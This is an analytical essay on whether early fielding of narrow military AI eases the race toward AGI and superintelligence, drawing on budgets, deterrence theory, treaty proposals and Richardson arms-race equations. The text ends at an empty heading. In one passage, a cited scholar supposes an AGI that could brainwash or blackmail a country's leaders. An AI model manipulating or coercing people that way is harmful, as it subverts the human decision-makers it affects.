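# Whether fielding narrower military AI early reduces pressure to build more powerful systems

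## The claim and what would have to be true

Since at least the 1980s, armed forces have used machines that can detect and shoot at targets on their own, mostly to stop missiles that arrive too fast for a person to react. These machines are an early form of narrow military AI, which is AI built for one military function, such as guiding a drone to a target. Separately, a small number of companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Several of them hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence would go further and far exceed human ability in nearly all domains.

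Part of the pressure to build more powerful systems is military. A state that got AGI or superintelligence well before anyone else might gain a decisive military advantage, meaning it could defeat or disarm any rival with acceptable losses. No government wants a rival to have that advantage, so each has a reason to hurry and to accept risks it would otherwise refuse.

Fielding narrow military AI early might reduce the pressure to build more powerful systems. The argument is that a country that already has working drones and missile defences is safer, so it can wait to build them. Others expect early fielding to speed up the race, because it would alarm rivals and make generals want more.

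Hardly anyone has set out the claim in full and stated the conditions it depends on. Readers mostly have to piece it together from related arguments, such as the physicist Max Tegmark's case for Tool AI (his term for controllable AI that helps people reach specific goals) or Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's writing on military AI. Much of the claim therefore remains unspecified, starting with whose demand for more powerful systems is supposed to fall.

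### Whose demand falls

The most modest version of the claim, the own-demand version, is only that once a state has narrow systems in service, its own leaders want stronger AI less.

In the rival-demand version, fielding narrower military AI early makes the other side less eager to build more powerful systems. China's leaders, for example, might look at American drones and interceptors, conclude that an attack would fail whatever software they had, and lose interest in a crash programme for AGI. Or they might copy the drones and feel safe enough without AGI.

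The overall-pace version holds that the world as a whole reaches very powerful AI later than it otherwise would. This version matters most to people worried about AGI, and it is by far the hardest to satisfy.

The same case can support one version of the claim and count against another. The US government might be content with its drone fleet while the Chinese government, alarmed by that fleet, spends heavily on frontier models. Or both governments might lose interest in frontier models while companies keep building them for banks, hospitals and software firms.

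Demand also differs from spending, so budget figures are only indirect evidence for a claim about demand. A defence ministry that spends its whole budget on drones will spend less on stronger AI, but its leaders may want stronger AI as much as ever and buy it when the budget recovers.

### Narrow jobs and weak systems

The narrow military AI already in the field is older and more mundane than readers might expect. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described the automatic mode on American warships. Once the crew switches it on, the ship's air and missile defence system detects incoming threats and shoots them down without further orders. The Patriot is a similar system based on land, and it hit friendly aircraft in two or so incidents in 2003. Some ground vehicles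 also have automatic defences against rockets.

Not every drone counts as narrow military AI. People were still steering most drones over the Ukrainian front by remote control when Scharre spoke to Rodriguez.

"Narrow" describes the job a system does, and a system with a narrow job can still be powerful. A warship's automatic defences react faster than any crew could, though they can do nothing else. A narrow job can also go to a general system, as when a logistics office uses a frontier model to forecast demand for spare parts. This is already happening. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the Pentagon is hurrying to bring commercial AI models into battle management, threat detection and supply chains.

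The distinction determines how each purchase counts as evidence. A ministry that buys interceptors with purpose-built software sends no money to the developers of frontier models, while one that buys access to a frontier model, even for a single routine task, funds those developers and becomes a military customer who will want the next model. Only the interceptors are narrow military AI as defined above, though a press release could describe both purchases as "limited military AI".

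### The chain of steps

For early fielding of narrow military AI to slow the overall pace of AI development as the claim's supporters hope, the narrow system has to meet a real security need, and leaders then have to see less need for a more powerful one. Rivals must also not respond with a more powerful system, and commercial developers must not build one anyway.

Each added condition makes the claim less likely to hold. If, for illustration, each had a 70 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 24 per cent. The claim can still hold if a condition is only partly met, because total pressure falls if one government cuts back by more than its rival adds. The own-demand version is less likely to fail because it depends on only two conditions, the security need and the change of mind among leaders. The rival-demand version requires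 the rival to want more powerful systems less, not just to refrain from building them.

**Meeting a security need.** Narrow AI seems best suited to meeting the need for deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail. The alternative, deterrence by punishment, means threatening to make the attacker regret an attack that the defender may be unable to stop. Scharre said in an 80,000 Hours interview that the key threshold for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is whether China's leaders think "they could get away with it". Drones and interceptors that persuaded them an invasion fleet would sink would be denial, while a threat to bomb Chinese ports after the landing would be punishment. Denial breaks down into bounded tasks that narrow systems can do, such as finding a ship or hitting a missile.

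The narrower systems also have to do their jobs reliably. An air defence system that fires on its own side's aircraft, or that an enemy can fool with a cheap decoy, leaves the need unmet and may strengthen the case for building a more powerful system.

Whether fielding narrow AI makes a military see less need for stronger AI depends on whether the two are substitutes or complements. A weapon is a substitute for another if having it lowers demand for the other, and a complement if having it raises that demand or makes the other more useful. Interceptors that reliably stop the missiles a country fears might substitute for an AI system meant to out-plan the enemy who fires them. Surveillance drones that send back more video than any staff can watch complement a general model that could process it.

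Narrow military AI is a substitute for stronger AI if a larger stock of narrow systems, with everything else unchanged, makes a state's leaders want less of the stronger kind. It is a complement if it makes them want more. But other things seldom stay unchanged, and a frightened government with a growing budget will buy more of both, so we can learn little from seeing both rise about whether they are substitutes or complements.

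Leaders may want AGI because they fear an enemy having it, and interceptors probably wouldn't ease that fear. Narrow weapons can replace stronger ones only for leaders who worry about conventional threats, such as an invasion or a missile strike.

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure, so that they arm in reply. This can happen even if neither side has bad intentions. Robert Jervis gave the idea its standard statement in 1978. Scharre applies it to military AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and adds a qualification from another political scientist, Charles Glaser. Making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, because it may deter the rival. The harm comes from the rival's response, and arming is sometimes rational even when a response is certain.

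Scharre's historical example is poison gas. Before chemical weapons were used in the First World War, German interest in them grew partly out of fear of French work on gas. Their use brought more suffering to soldiers on both sides and no significant advantage to either. With AI, he worries about speed. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines turned out to decide faster, even if they decided badly. A state in that position might automate more of its forces to keep up. That response would add more narrow AI and would not by itself break the chain. The chain breaks if the rival concludes that it cannot win with drones and looks for something that would make them irrelevant.

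Strategic stability means that rivals have little incentive to strike first or build up arms. Defensive systems can help by making a first strike pointless, although a rival may also see them as a shield behind which their owner could attack. Which effect is stronger depends on theories of offence and defence, but software is also hard to compare. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that governments can count aircraft and tanks and decide not to fight a stronger neighbour, whereas nobody can easily tell whose swarming algorithm is better without a war. A rival therefore also cannot easily verify that a system is narrow. Two drones may look identical from a satellite even if one has much better software, so a cautious planner will assume the better software.

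**Commercial developers.** Weapons are a minor reason for building powerful AI. Scharre compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and expects its larger long-run advantages to come from civilian uses that raise productivity. He cites the industrial revolution, when output per head between 1830 and 1890 more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia, and military power followed that growth. If that comparison is right, a government satisfied with its drones could still want the best general AI for its economy, and gain military strength later as a by-product. AI companies also have customers with no interest in weapons. The overall-pace version of the claim is weakest here, and narrow military AI has no obvious way of reducing these civilian incentives.

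### Is there an arms race to slow?

People who speak of pressure to build stronger AI often mean an AI arms race, and Scharre has argued for years that there isn't one. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. In an arms race, two or more countries of roughly comparable strength, with closely entangled foreign and defence policies, increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. The growth has to come from competition between them, not from domestic causes. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, which can reach 20 or 25.

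Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions on strength and entanglement, but he thinks they don't meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government, a research and news service, found $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a total above $700 billion. Private investment in AI was much larger, but most of it had nothing to do with weapons, so counting it would make "arms race" an even less accurate description.

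Scharre repeated the argument in October 2025, telling 80,000 Hours that AI took about 1 per cent of Pentagon spending and adding, "That's not even a priority." The figure came from a Bloomberg count that he dated to a couple of years earlier, and the Pentagon had no good count of its own.

His conclusion was reasonable at the time, but the evidence only loosely matches the definition. Wallace's test concerns how fast total military spending grows in at least two countries. The 0.7 per cent figure is one item's share of one country's budget in one year, and a small item can grow very fast for some time before its share becomes large.

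The Pentagon has since asked for that kind of growth. Its fiscal 2026 request listed autonomy as a separate category for the first time, at $13.4 billion, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. That sum isn't comparable with Scharre's percentages, because $9.4 billion of it was for uncrewed aircraft, including remotely piloted ones. In April 2026, the Pentagon requested $75 billion for drones and defences against them in fiscal 2027. Most of it was for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

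Congress has offered far less. Only $1 billion of DAWG's money was in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The rest depended on a separate $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass through reconciliation, a special budget procedure. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) noted in August that none of the congressional spending bills relied on that package. The House Appropriations Committee offered DAWG $1 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed an additional $3 billion, according to its bill summary, *Defense, 2027*. President Trump called for the $350 billion again on 12 November, but Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, reported that the full request looked unlikely to pass.

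Even the House figure is more than four times what DAWG received the year before, which meets any threshold for arms-race growth, but it is only about 0.1 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre's point about scale therefore holds for the amounts Congress has been willing to offer. It would be harder to defend if the Pentagon received the $75 billion it asked for, which is about 5 per cent of its total budget request.

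The total budget is closer to what Wallace had in mind, and the evidence from it is similarly mixed. The Congressional Research Service put the whole fiscal 2027 request at $1.45 trillion, 44 per cent above the amount enacted for 2026. Without the $350 billion package, the increase is roughly 9 per cent before inflation, just under Wallace's threshold. The Senate Appropriations Committee called its bill the largest annual discretionary investment in national defence in American history in real terms, but its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the bill came to 3.22 per cent of national output, well below the Cold War average. Some of the growth has little to do with China or AI, since the committee wanted to rebuild munitions stocks that the military operations of 2026 had shown to be low. An American budget also can't show an arms race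 by itself, because Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides.

Scharre prefers to call the contest an "adoption competition". He told 80,000 Hours that the best American laboratories might be six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones, while the American military was five years behind the frontier at best and perhaps ten. With that lag, a one-year lead at the frontier gives no advantage on the battlefield, and the advantage goes to the armed force that learns to use the technology it can already get. If he is right, military need has so far put little pressure on laboratories to build more powerful systems, so narrow systems have little pressure to relieve. The argument depends heavily on the lag, because a military that could run new models within months of their release would have a use for each improvement in them. The fiscal 2027 request also included $29.5 billion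 for secure data centres and AI supercomputers, which could shorten the lag.

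## Arguments for and against using narrow AI in place of general AI

Max Tegmark has come closest to proposing that states settle for narrower AI, although he gives military AI only one sentence. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) attacks the "entente" strategy, a name he takes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and from the American research organisation RAND. Under that strategy, a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries, use its lead to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that supported it.

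Tegmark expects China to race to build AGI if the West does. He calls this a suicide race, unlike an ordinary arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. He thinks both sides would lose once either built AGI, because he expects people to build it before they know how to control it.

Tegmark's alternative is to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI. Governments would allow any AI tool that met national safety standards, as they do with drugs and aircraft, but would hold AGI back until its developers could show quantitatively that it was safe. His examples are jet engines, which have less than a 0.0001 per cent chance of failing per hour, and nuclear reactors, which must have less than a 0.0001 per cent risk of meltdown per year. The standards would cover the development of AGI as well as its use. Each government would adopt them in its own interest, and the United States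 and China would then have a reason to align their rules and press other countries to follow.

According to Tegmark, armed forces fit easily into this plan because today's military AI is tool AI and commanders don't want to lose control of their technology.

In Tegmark's plan, safety standards hold AGI back, and narrow AI tools make the wait tolerable. He argues that a country can prosper without AGI because, for now, it would add little to what tools can deliver. Narrow military AI could support that argument, since a government that can defend itself with tools gives up less by accepting a ban. But Tegmark doesn't claim that military leaders with good drones will lose interest in AGI, and nothing in his argument suggests that tools alone would slow its development if governments never agreed to the ban.

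"Tool" is also a broader category than "narrow", since it includes a frontier model that an officer can control and uses to plan deliveries. A military may want control over a system and still lack it, as the Patriot missile system's friendly-fire incidents in 2003 showed.

### Adoption ahead of AGI

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn also want the United States to concentrate on the AI it already has, but for a different reason. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, they argue that Washington risks losing to China by chasing AGI. Researchers can't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows what would count as reaching it. The best language models of 2025 still reasoned shallowly, lacked long-term memory and made things up, much as models had in 2022. Horowitz and Kahn doubted that superintelligence was imminent, and wanted policymakers to treat the contest as "a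 marathon, not a sprint".

Horowitz and Kahn argue from history that inventions matter only once people have learned to use them widely. Benjamin Franklin showed in 1752 that lightning was electricity, but most homes had no power outlets until well over a century later. A German engineer invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company whose advantage was in production. Horowitz and Kahn think China is acting on this lesson. Its AI Plus Initiative aims for widespread adoption in particular industries by 2027, and although China also invests in AGI, they think it emphasizes spreading the technology it can already get.

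They therefore want the US government to train its staff to use AI, modernise its computers and data, and spend billions of dollars on procurement, above all for the Pentagon. Many of the uses they have in mind are routine, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance or processing acquisition paperwork. A commentary from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had already praised the White House for leaving the term AGI out of its AI Action Plan and called for evidence-based strategies for deployment and adoption.

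Horowitz and Kahn's plan for competing better might well speed up the competition. They concede that some of the policies they favour "will also hasten the arrival of more advanced systems", such as investment in the power supply and the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductors and research. They also want agencies to accept offers from OpenAI and Anthropic of nearly free access to language models, and they hope that successful government projects will encourage private firms to buy more AI. An official who followed their advice might talk less about AGI while sending more money and customers to the companies trying to build it. Much of what they recommend is therefore a complement to more powerful AI, in the sense used in the previous section.

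### Would superintelligence be decisive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the main reason to think narrow weapons would be a poor substitute for general AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and that if they worked on weapons, they could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

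Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had had time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and would hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

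If he is right, a country can't substitute drones and interceptors for superintelligence, because a country with superintelligence would soon have far better drones and interceptors. Today's narrow systems would then be as outmatched as Iraq's tanks were.

The analogy leaves out the time needed for production, however. The coalition in 1991 had a lead in equipment that factories had already built and crews had already trained on, whereas a lead in superintelligence would at first be a lead in designs. Aschenbrenner relies on robot factories to turn designs into equipment quickly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is more cautious, noting that even if a superintelligence worked out how to build a complete missile defence, the speed of construction might depend on the industry a country already had. A country that could already mass-produce drones would likewise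 get more out of a superintelligence that designed better ones, so drone factories are valuable in the race as a complement to superintelligence, whether or not they can replace it.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a very large lead in AI would free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. He argues that invading a nuclear-armed state would remain dangerous however good the invader's AGI-run drone swarms were, because the defender could still wipe out several of the invader's cities. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues that RAND produced with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

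Fearon goes through the ways AGI might remove that danger and finds an answer to most of them. If AGI could hack into nuclear command systems, the defender could disconnect them from outside networks. If it could stop missiles, the defender could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, as traffickers already smuggle drugs. No intelligence could predict which plan of attack a general would choose by tossing a coin in private. A disarming first strike would also need an enormous number of things to go right the first time, with no chance of a realistic rehearsal. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser worries.

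Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, extends the doubts to conventional war. Armies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect planner would often lose. Germany conquered France in 1940 through deception, but its attacking army could have been cut off if the French and British commanders had understood the plan sooner. Even the best gamble an AGI could find might fail. Enemies also adapt, as they have in Ukraine by using jamming and nets against drones, so an army would have to keep replacing its best machines.

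Two of Weisiger's remarks support the case for narrow AI more directly than anything in Tegmark. He expects many of the military benefits of AI's speed to arrive well before AGI, and advanced AI to make well-supplied, well-prepared defences even harder to break. If most of the benefit comes early and favours the defender, a country with good narrow systems has less to fear from a rival's AGI and less to gain from its own. However, he is reasoning from the general character of war and cannot test these predictions on a military that has AGI.

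This disagreement leaves a fairly small range of cases in which narrow AI could substitute for general AI. If superintelligence would be decisive, drones can't satisfy the demand for it. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons already protect the countries that have them against the worst military uses of superintelligence. Narrow systems could matter most where AGI would be useful but not decisive and where nuclear threats aren't believable, such as in the defence of a country that has no nuclear weapons of its own.

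Leaders also have to agree with the sceptics before their demand for more powerful systems will fall. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. A government that wrongly expected a disarming strike might still race to build AGI, or attack first. A successful display of drones wouldn't obviously correct the mistake, and might reinforce it by making AI look more powerful.

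### Why racing might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Aschenbrenner's premises for the sake of argument but reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. If so, they argue, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. It might use a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, preferring the risk of escalation to permanent subjection.

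Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations, and they see problems with each. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States wouldn't need to race either. It might keep the project secret, but this is unlikely because the project would need huge data centres and spies could expose it. Or China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win the race, but the race would then have to be close, leaving neither side time for safety.

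Katzke and Futerman see two dangers besides war. A lead that rivals couldn't close would probably require AI to improve extremely fast, which is when people would find it hardest to control. And a system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give the few people in charge of it the power to take over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would do better to race whatever the other did.

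The type of game depends on whether a leader would rather be the only one with superintelligence or have nobody possess it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but a leader who thought that risk small, and the risk of war manageable, might well prefer to win. Aschenbrenner reasons in roughly this way. He calls the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful" because he thinks each side would be too tempted to break out and too afraid that the other was about to. He also thinks a long lead is good for safety, since a country two years ahead can pause for six months without losing its lead, unlike a country two months ahead. On his view, if America put off superintelligence in favour of drones, it would lose some of the lead that would let it pause for safety.

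Narrow weapons do little to settle this dispute. They can't protect a state from a rival that cheats and gets superintelligence, because both sides assume that superintelligence would overwhelm such weapons. They could still meet a country's ordinary military needs while an agreement on superintelligence was in force, a possibility that Katzke and Futerman allow for.

### Building drones while threatening data centres

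*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a world in which states use narrow military AI and also build more general systems. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the AI company Scale AI. They think mass production of drones and robots is nearly inevitable for any state that wants to defend itself in future wars. They want Western countries to stop depending on Chinese parts, and they recommend crisis hotlines in case a drone crosses a disputed border. They also favour using AI in command systems and cyberattacks, with people approving the more serious decisions.

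Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rather than the drones, to deter the pursuit of superintelligence. Under MAIM, any state that tries to gain sole control through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would start with spying and move on to quiet interference, such as corrupting training data. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants and, as a last resort, bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this situation largely exists already, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage.

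Early fielding of narrow AI could conflict with deterrence of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues say that above-ground data centres can't currently be protected from hypersonic missiles, and they consider this stabilising. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable, and they suggest similar understandings against fortifying data centres. Interceptors are among the most promising kinds of narrow military AI. If they became good enough to guard a data centre, they would remove the last threat in the MAIM sequence and make it safer for a state to pursue superintelligence.

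Sabotage through software might still work, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if frontier projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. A state with strong cyber and missile defences would have little to fear from either threat.

*Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't clearly separate acceptable drones from destabilising AI either. Hendrycks and colleagues list "next-generation drones" among the superweapons that could give a state sweeping advantages without cancelling its enemy's nuclear deterrent. A rival that read the list would have reason to treat an advanced drone programme as part of the threat.

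### Whether treaties could exempt narrow military AI

A treaty against superintelligence would have to settle what happens to less capable military AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, has produced a detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The coalition would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, approve and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and leave smaller ones alone. Anyone with more than 16 top-end 2025 AI chips, together worth about $500,000, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

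The main text describes explicit exceptions for safe AI built for a particular application, giving self-driving cars as the example and not mentioning weapons. The computation limits would still exempt much narrow military AI, because they apply to the size of a training run and not to its purpose. A model trained with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need no more approval to guide a drone to a tank than to guide a tractor. A general model for military planning would probably exceed the limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum computation.

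The size of a training run is a reasonable stand-in for generality today, but it becomes less reliable over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a training run at the legal limit would achieve what now takes 27 times as much computation. They therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms too. Such restrictions could apply to military laboratories that build only narrow weapons, since a more efficient way of training a drone may also be a more efficient way of training a general model.

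Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on all AI is infeasible. They suggest a treaty on superintelligence that leaves autonomous drones and automated cyberwarfare to separate agreements. Inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project by its enormous data centres, and states could make this easier by training frontier models and running military AI at different sites. They add that this method would become less reliable if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with far fewer chips.

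Their optimism draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who have since written more pessimistically about AI. Vaynman and Volpe ask how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian versions are often the same and checking would expose military and economic secrets to inspectors. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for instance with watermarks or distinct hardware.

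The two positions are compatible because one concerns distinguishing superintelligence projects from all other AI, while the other concerns distinguishing military AI from civilian AI. A treaty that exempted narrow military AI would require inspectors to distinguish narrow from general systems inside armed forces, where secrecy is greatest. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector might one day examine the code on site and report only whether it complies, though they call the idea speculative. Until such a method works, governments could probably verify limits on the largest data centres but would have to trust each other's statements about what the smaller military ones were for.

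### How distant is superintelligence?

The case for putting adoption first depends partly on superintelligence being distant. In September 2025, Horowitz and Kahn could point to GPT-5 as an ordinary improvement. Lindsay (2025) went further in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, putting the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He argued that machines can gather data and fire weapons but can't take over the judgement that connects the two, because they have no stake in the outcome. A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport still held a similar view. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he wrote that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He dismissed the idea that models will design their own successors as a story that futurists have told since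 the 1960s.

Other writers expected powerful AI much sooner. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI would automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. They warned that the AI systems doing the research might then produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

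Even Lindsay noted that Anthropic's developers were already using its model, Claude, to help write software for new versions of Claude. He called removing people from that process entirely "a big if", and a model that helps its developers is still far from one that designs its own successor.

None of this proves that superintelligence is close. The early dates are forecasts, and Scher and colleagues say that the distance to automated AI research is unclear. But with estimates so far apart, policymakers can't safely assume that they have decades. Horowitz and Kahn's argument that new technology takes years to spread holds whether the early or the later dates are right, but their advice to prepare for a contest that may last a generation depends on the later dates.

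Short timelines would also make narrow AI less likely to relieve the pressure to build more powerful AI. Congress had still not agreed to most of the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 drone request in November 2026. If Brundage's forecast is right, few of those drones will be in service early enough to change anyone's mind about building more powerful systems. Short timelines are less of a problem for Tegmark's plan. He wants to hold AGI back because nobody can control it, and that concern becomes more urgent as AGI gets closer. But his plan needs safety standards to arrive quickly, and drones don't help with that.

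### Demand that weapons can't satisfy

Even if a government lost all military interest in AGI, developers would still have most of their reasons for building it. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) contrasts a Chinese strategy of long-term development with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise describe several "AI Manhattan Projects" that powerful corporations, rather than governments, are funding.

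Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that cumulative investment in American data centres will reach $3 trillion by 2029. The Pentagon's $29.5 billion computing request is about 1 per cent of that. The comparison is rough, since the request covers one year and the forecast covers several, and not every data centre trains frontier models, but it suggests that military money is a small part of the total. Lindsay suspects a bubble, and a financial crash could slow frontier development far more than any change in defence policy.

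Narrow AI might satisfy some of the commercial demand too. Katzke and Futerman think it plausible that several superhuman but narrow systems could together provide economic benefits similar to AGI's. A drug company, for example, might be content with a system that only designs drugs. But these would be civilian products, and fielding drones or interceptors wouldn't bring them sooner.

Military fears still matter commercially, because companies use them to win political support. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, AI companies have promoted the idea of a race with China, and it has served their interests. Just after Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Tegmark suspects that the case for scaling quickly may also be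 a way to avoid regulation.

Early fielding could have an indirect effect, because a government that felt protected by its drones and interceptors might be less receptive to warnings about China and more willing to regulate frontier models. But the companies would still have a strong argument against acting alone. Scher and colleagues, who want development to stop, estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

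## Models of arms races with a weaker and a stronger weapon

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist who studied the causes of the two world wars. He thought that people drifting towards war follow "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical", and mechanical behaviour is something equations can describe. If x and y are the quantities of arms that two countries hold, Richardson's equations are:

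dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the upper equation, dx/dt is the speed at which the first country's arsenal grows. The term ky stands for fear. The more arms the second country has, the faster the first adds to its own, and k measures how strongly it reacts. The term −ax stands for the burden of paying for arms, which slows growth as the arsenal gets larger. The constant g stands for hostility, which would make the country arm even against an unarmed neighbour. In the lower equation, l, b and h are the corresponding constants for the second country.

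Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, call a and b the coefficients of "economic self-restraint" and k and l those of "mutual fear". The arsenals settle at a steady level if ab > kl. If the second country adds one unit of arms, the first eventually adds k/a units in reply, and the second answers each of those with l/b units, so each round of additions is kl/ab times the size of the last. The rounds therefore shrink if ab > kl, while both arsenals grow without limit if ab < kl.

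With a and b at 2, k and l at 1, and g and h at 10, each country ends up with 10 units of arms. If k and l rise to 1.9, each ends up with 100, and if they go above 2, arms grow without limit. A modest increase in fear can therefore greatly increase both countries' arms when k and l are already close to 2.

Faria and Martynyuk add a delay to the equations, because spying, parliamentary debate and factory construction all take time. They prove that a long enough delay turns a steady balance into growing swings even when ab > kl. In the example with 10 units each, this happens once the delay exceeds about half a year, if the unit of time is a year. They conclude that beyond some reaction time peace is impossible even if both sides want it, but this depends on the odd assumption that countries are as slow to notice their own arsenals as their rival's. If only the reaction to the rival is slow,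 ab > kl is still enough for stability.

### Adding a second weapon

Richardson's equations can't settle whether narrow military AI reduces demand for more powerful systems, because they represent each country's arms as a single number. Drones and superintelligence both add to that number, so the equations can't show a country buying more of one weapon and less of another. Fielding drones raises a country's total, which slows its own arming through the burden term and speeds up its rival's through the fear term.

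One remedy is to give the stronger weapon an equation of its own. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two countries' stocks of the stronger system, and n₁ and n₂ their stocks of narrow ones:

ds₁/dt = ks₂ + mn₂ − as₁ − cn₁ + g

Narrow systems are a substitute for the stronger system if c is positive and a complement if c is negative. The new fear term, mn₂, measures how much a rival's narrow systems make a country want the stronger system.

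With the same numbers as before, each country would have 10 units of the stronger system if neither had narrow ones. In this example, only the first country fields narrow systems, 10 units of them, and c is 0.5. If m is 0.2, the first country's stock of the stronger system falls to 7.3 and its rival's falls to 9.7. The rival is a little alarmed by the narrow systems, but more reassured by the first country's cut in the stronger one. If m is 0.6, the first country still cuts back, to 8.7, but its rival goes up to 12.3 and the total rises from 20 to 21. In that case, the own-demand version of the claim is true and the other two are false.

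Nobody knows the values of c and m for AI. The equations also assume that governments react without thinking ahead and that the competition has no finish line. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, distinguish races to build up existing weapons from races to be first with a new technology, where the winner may gain a sudden and very large advantage. Drone production looks like the first kind of race, while the pursuit of superintelligence is closer to the second.

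### Offence, defence and how to tell them apart

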